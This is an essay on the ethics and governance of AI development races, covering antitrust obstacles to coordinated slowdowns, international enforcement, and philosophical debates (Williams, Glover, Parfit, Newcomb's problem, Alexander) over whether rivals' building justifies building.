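In most industries, competitors that agreed to slow down product development would be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it banned its members from competing on price because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself could be dangerous. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

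Companies have also misused cooperation of this kind. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay devices that reduced smog. They settled without admitting it.

Critics suspect something similar in AI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, another investor, considers Amodei sincere but notes that his proposals would benefit his business in the long term. On the evening after Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

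Companies can avoid part of the antitrust problem by acting alone. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law before working on safety, and Anthropic's winter delay came close to what Sacks had demanded. But a pause by one company avoids antitrust trouble only because it binds nobody else. It would be better for the government to set the limits, since companies may lawfully lobby for a rule together and then obey it. However, they could still write the rule to suit themselves.

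Which companies a joint agreement favors depends partly on the form of the limit. A ceiling on capability lets followers catch up, so the leaders lose their advantage. If everyone has to slow down in proportion, the order stays much the same, which is what Sacks and Gurley fear. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would probably delay the leaders first. The cost of evaluators and audits could instead favor the leaders, because a small company can afford them less easily than Google can.

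### Who enforces a global agreement?

An international pause needs someone who can find secret data centres and act against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Carlsmith mentions a milder proposal, in which countries build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, so that each could act if cooperation broke down. Under either proposal, a mistaken accusation could start a war.

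Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. The parties to an agreement that let safety research continue would have to decide who may do it, and might place the most advanced AI under one authority. A body able to enforce its decisions everywhere would resemble a world government, and he doubts this would be desirable even if it greatly lowered the risk from misaligned AI. Restraint by one developer creates much less of this danger because it doesn't require forcing anyone else to stop.

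Supporters of an agreement can reply that the world already restrains dangerous technologies without such a body, through treaties, inspectors and export controls. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 barred its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to anyone outside an AI agreement. China's chip industry has weakened this threat, though its factories still produce far fewer advanced chips than those countries do.

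An inspectorate with few powers would be less dangerous, but also easier to defy. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. The agency could report this to the United Nations but could not make North Korea comply. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Despite such problems, Carlsmith supports building the means to slow AI down, but he accepts that the available forms of restraint could do more harm than good even while a serious risk of misalignment remains.

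## Does the fact that others would build it justify building it?

A treaty with inspectors could take years, and developers have to decide what to build in the meantime. Suppose a careful developer concludes that building would slightly lower the total risk, because a rival would otherwise build something worse. The developer still has to ask whether that makes building right. Philosophers debated this justification long before AI companies used it, and their examples included weapons laboratories and stolen lunches.

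### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends the view that only consequences matter and Bernard Williams attacks it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

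A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept, since his family gains an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams expects many people to doubt this. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each person is specially responsible for his own actions. In their view, if George refuses and the zealot speeds up the research, George is responsible for the result because he could have prevented it. Williams calls this negative responsibility.

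He also thinks the utilitarian answer attacks George's integrity. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. A utilitarian treats this conviction as one preference among many, and expects George to drop it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful. George's actions then depend more on the zealot's ambitions than on George's own beliefs.

Williams doesn't think integrity always comes first. In his other case, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks Jim probably should, though he denies the answer is obvious. Supporters of building can say that AI is closer to Jim's case than to George's, because so many lives are at stake. But Jim knows whom he will save and the captives want him to do it, whereas a developer can't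 be sure its system will save anyone, and the people it endangers have had no comparable say.

Critics can accuse George of protecting his own conscience while others bear the consequences. Williams answers that George's discomfort expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, so calling him squeamish merely assumes that his judgement is mistaken. This is a fair reply, but George's integrity doesn't show that he is right, because people can be just as committed to a terrible cause. Williams's example also involves chemical and biological weapons, which makes refusal look better than it would in many other industries. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of the weapons industry, argues that arms makers sometimes play a morally valuable role. AI also has far more peaceful uses than nerve gas.

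Another reply is that refusing might have good effects that the simple calculation omits, such as setting an example. Williams thinks this is implausible for George, because nobody is watching him. He adds that such effects depend on how public the act is and who performs it. The head of a leading AI company is among the most public figures in business, so these effects give that person a better reason to refuse than they give George. The experiments and historical cases suggest that the effect would be real but partial.

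George's laboratory also has only one vacancy. If he takes it, the zealot can't, and the research goes more slowly. When a careful company builds advanced AI, it rarely keeps its rivals from building it too. An individual researcher's position is much more like George's, because a company usually hires one person for a post. Williams's worry about integrity also fits the researcher better. A company has no life to build around its convictions, although its founders and staff do.

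### Small shares and thresholds

Glover (1975) examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought most people would not take it very seriously, although anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute. The excuse works much better in some situations than in others.

The difference one person makes sometimes only looks small. A donor can't end a famine but may save one person from it, and that person's life matters no less because others are starving too. In other cases, each act's effect is too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred baked beans each. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits develop moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every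 plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, which he calls the Principle of Divisibility. Here that fraction is one lunch.

A student quoted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes on the essay, objects that a fraction of a harm may be too small to make an act wrong. Each person in Los Angeles, for example, adds only a little to the smog. This objection is weaker when the total harm is enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with 5,000 employees adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. That amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each employee.

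Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, warns against dividing up totals like this. In his example, four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of the four could leave and save ten other people by himself, and a fifth person would take his place on the platform. If he stays, his share of the credit for the miners is 25 lives, which is more than ten. But if he leaves, all 110 people live, so "someone else will do it" is an excellent reason for him to go. By the same logic, an AI researcher doesn't cause 16,000 expected deaths by taking a job that someone equally skilled would otherwise take. The researcher's effect could be close to zero, or even positive.

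Other harms happen only when a threshold is crossed, just as a candidate wins an election only with enough votes. An act far from the threshold on either side makes no difference, so the excuse holds for someone who knows their act is that far away. People rarely know this, and Parfit points out that even a tiny chance of a huge harm matters. He considers engineers who ignore any part of a nuclear reactor that has only a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe. With a thousand such parts in each of a hundred reactors, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. A developer that trains a slightly more capable model is in a similar position if it doesn't know how far away the danger threshold is.

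A small act can also start what Glover calls a spiral. A political party that loses a few votes looks less likely to win, so more voters abandon it. AI companies could abandon precautions in the same way, each citing the last one to do so. The exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote into their safety policies carry this danger.

### When the harm would happen anyway

The replacement argument depends most on overdetermined harms, in which two or more acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither shot made things worse, since the man would have died from the other. He still thinks both people acted wrongly, because together they killed a man who would have lived if neither had fired. Likewise, if seven companies would each build a lethal system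 whatever the others did, no company could excuse itself by saying that the other six would have built one anyway.

Parfit adds a condition that may help some builders. He says the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose X gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this and acts to save someone else's life in a way that also kills the poisoned man, instantly and painlessly. Y would not have acted this way if the man had been healthy. The man would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so X is responsible for the harm and Y is not.

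A careful developer that builds only because of a reckless rival would like its case to be like Y's. But Y knows that the poison is already in the man's body, while the developer only expects its rival to build. Y's act also leaves the victim no worse off, while the developer's system adds a risk of its own. The comparison is strongest if the rival is certain to succeed and the careful system would replace the rival's. It fails if both developers say they are merely responding to each other. If that is true, either could have ended the race by stopping, so neither can blame the other.

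Another problem with the excuse is that, if everybody believed it, people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. The solution in Glover's essay, as Pomona College (2021) summarises it, is to keep the idea among a small number of people who understand it. It is too late for that in AI, because chief executives publish the argument in essays and any competitor can repeat it.

### Good intentions on both sides

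Parfit shows that ordinary morality, and not only greed, can produce the problem behind races. Most people think parents should put their own children first. Suppose each of two parents can give either 1 unit of benefit to their own child or 3 units to the other's child. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who puts their own child first gets that child one extra unit. But if both do this, each child gets 1 unit, when each would have got 3 if both had helped the other's child. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, though neither parent is selfish.

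Two governments that each put their own citizens' safety first can end up in the same position. So can two companies that each want the most careful company to win, if each is sure that it is the most careful. Parfit argues that this kind of failure can't happen to people who share a single aim, such as the best outcome for everybody, and who successfully follow it. Many AI developers say they share that aim. If they are sincere, much of the conflict comes from different beliefs about whom to trust and how large the danger is, and better evidence could do more to end it than appeals to conscience.

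Parfit thinks people should revise a morality that defeats itself in this way, so that each parent helps the other's child. But he thinks people have a duty to contribute only if they believe enough others will too. His argument therefore gives more support to a commitment to stop if enough others stop than to stopping alone.

### A rival's choice as evidence

A developer that doesn't expect to influence its rivals might still have a reason to hold back, if its own choice is a clue to theirs. Decision theorists have disagreed about such reasons since the 1960s, when the physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle about them. A woman sees $1,000 next to a closed box. She can take the box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000, and left the box empty otherwise.

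Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects. The woman can't change what is in the box, so they tell her to take both and be $1,000 richer whatever the box contains. Evidential decision theorists choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that she performs it. People who leave the $1,000 nearly always find $1 million, so they tell her to leave it.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each also receives $1 million if the other leaves his $1,000. If the two think alike, each prisoner's choice predicts the other's, as the predictor's guess does in Newcomb's problem. The developers' prisoner's dilemma has the same form, since a developer gets 1 point for racing, whatever its rival does, and another 3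 points if its rival holds back.

Lewis favoured causal reasoning and would have taken the money. A causal reasoner treats the rival's choice as fixed, so racing is worth one point more than holding back, however similar the two developers are. For an evidential reasoner, the answer depends on *r*, the probability that the rival makes the same choice. Holding back is worth 3*r* and racing is worth *r* + 4(1 − *r*), or 4 − 3*r*, so holding back is better only when *r* is above two thirds.

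| Chance that the rival chooses alike (*r*) | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The choices of Lewis's prisoners need to match only 50.05% of the time, because $1 million is so much more than $1,000. Developers' choices need to match much more often, because a rival's restraint is worth only three times as much to them as racing. In the assurance game, where racing alone earns 2, matching more than 50% of the time is enough.

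The formula assumes that the match is equally likely whichever choice the developer makes. More generally, on evidential reasoning, restraint is better in the prisoner's dilemma when the rival is more than 33 percentage points likelier to hold back if the developer holds back than if the developer races. A rival that almost always races, or almost always holds back, can't meet this condition, because its behaviour barely varies with the developer's own.

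Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, took the argument further in his Scientific American column in 1983. He called people superrational if they are rational, know that the others are equally rational, and conclude that they will all reach the same answer. Superrational players of a prisoner's dilemma will either all hold back or all race, so they hold back.

Hofstadter tested this on twenty of his friends, many of them scientists. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Hofstadter had chosen thoughtful people who had something in common, but two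 picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. That was not similar enough for evidential reasoning to recommend cooperation, which with these payoffs requires a chance above 71%.

### Are real developers similar enough?

Leading AI companies read the same research, use similar methods and hire one another's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after alarming incidents in July 2026, but this may be because they faced similar events rather than because they reasoned similarly.

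Suppose two companies both tend to pause when they read frightening research. If one pauses, an outsider can infer that the research is frightening and that the other will probably pause too. But the company learns nothing new from its own decision, because it has already read the research. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. On this view, evidential reasoning matters only if a developer learns something new about how it and its rivals think by making its decision.

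How much a developer's own decision tells it about others also depends on what it has already seen. Suppose it knows nothing about how often developers hold back and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. With only its own decision as evidence, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance that the next developer will choose the same way. The next developer is then 33 percentage points more likely to hold back if this one does, and restraint and racing come out exactly equal. If the developer has already watched three others hold back and three race, the chance that the next one holds back is 56% if it holds back itself and 44% if it races. That difference is only 11 points, far short of the 33 at which the two options are equal. Real developers have watched each other for years, so their situation is closer to the second case.

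The number of developers makes this harder still. Suppose one company's restraint is strong enough evidence about six others to raise the chance of each stopping from 50% to 80%. If the six otherwise choose independently, the chance that all of them stop rises from under 2% to only 26%.

Evidential reasoning is also poorly suited to the fear of a worse successor. A reckless rival is dangerous because it thinks differently from a careful company, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger, so the careful company's choice is very weak evidence of what the rival will do. The choice is better evidence about a rival that thinks similarly, but there is less reason to fear that rival's system. Anthropic's choices might be evidence about OpenAI's, for example, but OpenAI is the rival Anthropic has the least reason to race on safety grounds.

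Few companies are likely to reason this way. Irving doubts that they will act on ambiguous evidence about competitors, and a company's own decision is more ambiguous evidence than most. A developer that announces a pause and waits to see who joins doesn't need the theory, because its rivals can respond to the announcement and causal reasoning fully accounts for that.

### Is building wrong whatever rivals do?

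Some people think that no calculation about rivals could justify building a system that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz comes close to this position in the dispute over SURA, the view that careful companies and employees should stop even if nobody follows. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who judges some acts wrong regardless of their consequences), but that building such a system seems "rather deontologically evil". He also writes that anyone who decides to continue needs "a damn good reason". This puts the burden of proof on the builder but leaves open whether a worse rival could be a good enough reason.

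In *What Deontological Bars?*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander had already asked where such prohibitions come from. He starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Even someone who foresees that a killing would save lives should refuse, partly because many more people think they have such foresight than actually do. Everyone is safer if nobody may act on such foresight. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies, since more of them believe they are the careful one than can be right.

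Alexander considers the principle that people should act only in ways they would want everybody to act, but objects that it would require Ukraine to disband its army. After several revisions, he settles on the rule that people should not do things that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm against doing them has broken down so badly that following it means cooperating while an enemy defects. He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies has broken down this badly, because tens of thousands of people already work for them and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars. He therefore thinks that supporting the least irresponsible ones is allowed.

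Alexander notices an ugly implication of his rule. It would permit someone to become a concentration camp guard if they could be 90% as brutal as the average guard, a case someone had raised on Twitter. He thinks that to refuse the job, a person has to act as if everyone would follow the same rule while knowing that they won't, and he can't see how to reconcile that with Ukraine keeping its army.

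One way to resolve this is to look at whom each person harms. A Ukrainian soldier fights invaders, while even the mildest guard hurts innocent prisoners. An AI developer resembles the guard in this respect, because it endangers people who threaten nobody and never agreed to the risk. But the harm is only possible, and the developer may also bring those people large benefits. People accept that combination from airlines, where the risk is tiny. A prohibition on building dangerous AI has to start at some level of risk, and a developer that estimates a 10% chance of its own system causing extinction would be above any level that people accept elsewhere.

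Buterin has more faith in universal rules. Citing the golden rule and Kant, he asks people to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He warns that sincerity is not enough, because people who are sure they must win are often fighting others whose cause is just as good. A rule that whoever feels most careful should build first would fail his test.

Glover was sceptical of asking "what if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. "Build powerful AI" sounds disastrous as a universal rule. "Build it only if a worse developer would otherwise build it first" sounds much better, but each developer would be judging whether its own rivals were worse. A rule that left this judgement to outsiders would be easier to defend. It would also forbid much of what companies now do on their own authority.

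*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, the pseudonymous writer TFD's reply to Alexander's post, argues that such a prohibition applies only to people who believe the company they support is likely to cause great harm. On this view, someone who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible may be mistaken but does not break the prohibition, so critics should dispute the belief rather than accuse the person of wrongdoing. This is sensible advice for an argument, but it leads to an odd result in AI. The developers who warn most loudly about extinction would be the guiltiest, while a careless company that had never thought about it would be innocent. Most people also blame those who don't try to find out whether they are endangering others, and that principle would count against the careless company.

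### Refusing when refusal makes things worse

Alexander's best argument is that keeping to a rule can lead to deaths. He imagines one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and another whose product has an 80% chance of taking it over. If both outcomes meant extinction and only one system could ever exist, helping the second company would save about 800 million lives on average. Anyone who refused would have to justify valuing a clean conscience above those lives. Williams's reply about squeamishness is much harder to accept at that scale, and he might not have made it, given his view of Jim's case.

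But the example assumes that the second company replaces the first, that the figures are right, and that people have no better option than these two companies.

In his reply to Buterin, which Pace quotes, Alexander also compares the AI race to party politics. He thinks both main American parties include many bad people and lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. In an election, a victory for one party keeps the other out of office, which may not be true of the AI race. A candidate also doesn't make the office more dangerous by running for it.

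As with his drug cartels, the better side in Pace's other examples adds to the danger. In one example, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would create a smoke cloud that kills all crops and causes human extinction. Badistan secretly builds an arsenal so it can threaten extinction and seize power from Goodistan, the leading country. A third country, Thirdistan, races to make the same threat first, intending to disarm Badistan afterwards. In another example, people are dying from an addictive social network called TwitBook. A group responds by building FaceSpace, which is just as deadly, and promises to make it safe once everybody has joined. Pace asks whether anyone should reward Thirdistan or join FaceSpace.

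In the nuclear example, Pace asks what Goodistan should do about Thirdistan after it has discovered and disrupted Badistan's plan. By then Thirdistan's original excuse is gone, so punishing it looks easy to justify. Punishment would be much harder to justify if Badistan were still weeks from success and nobody else could stop it, which is the situation Alexander has in mind. The social network example is fairer to Alexander, because TwitBook is still killing people when Pace asks whether to join its competitor, FaceSpace. But most readers would probably still refuse, since FaceSpace would kill people too and promises to improve only after it has won.

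Physicists once faced a real version of Pace's nuclear question. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds the reasons scientists gave for building the atomic bomb "eerily similar" to those he hears from AI developers. Many had joined the Manhattan Project for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, so he resigned and went back to Britain.

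Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He wrote in 1985 that the reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. The rival that had justified the work was gone, but the scientists had other reasons to continue. A developer that builds AI only because of worse rivals could guard against this by publishing, before it starts, what evidence about those rivals would make it stop.
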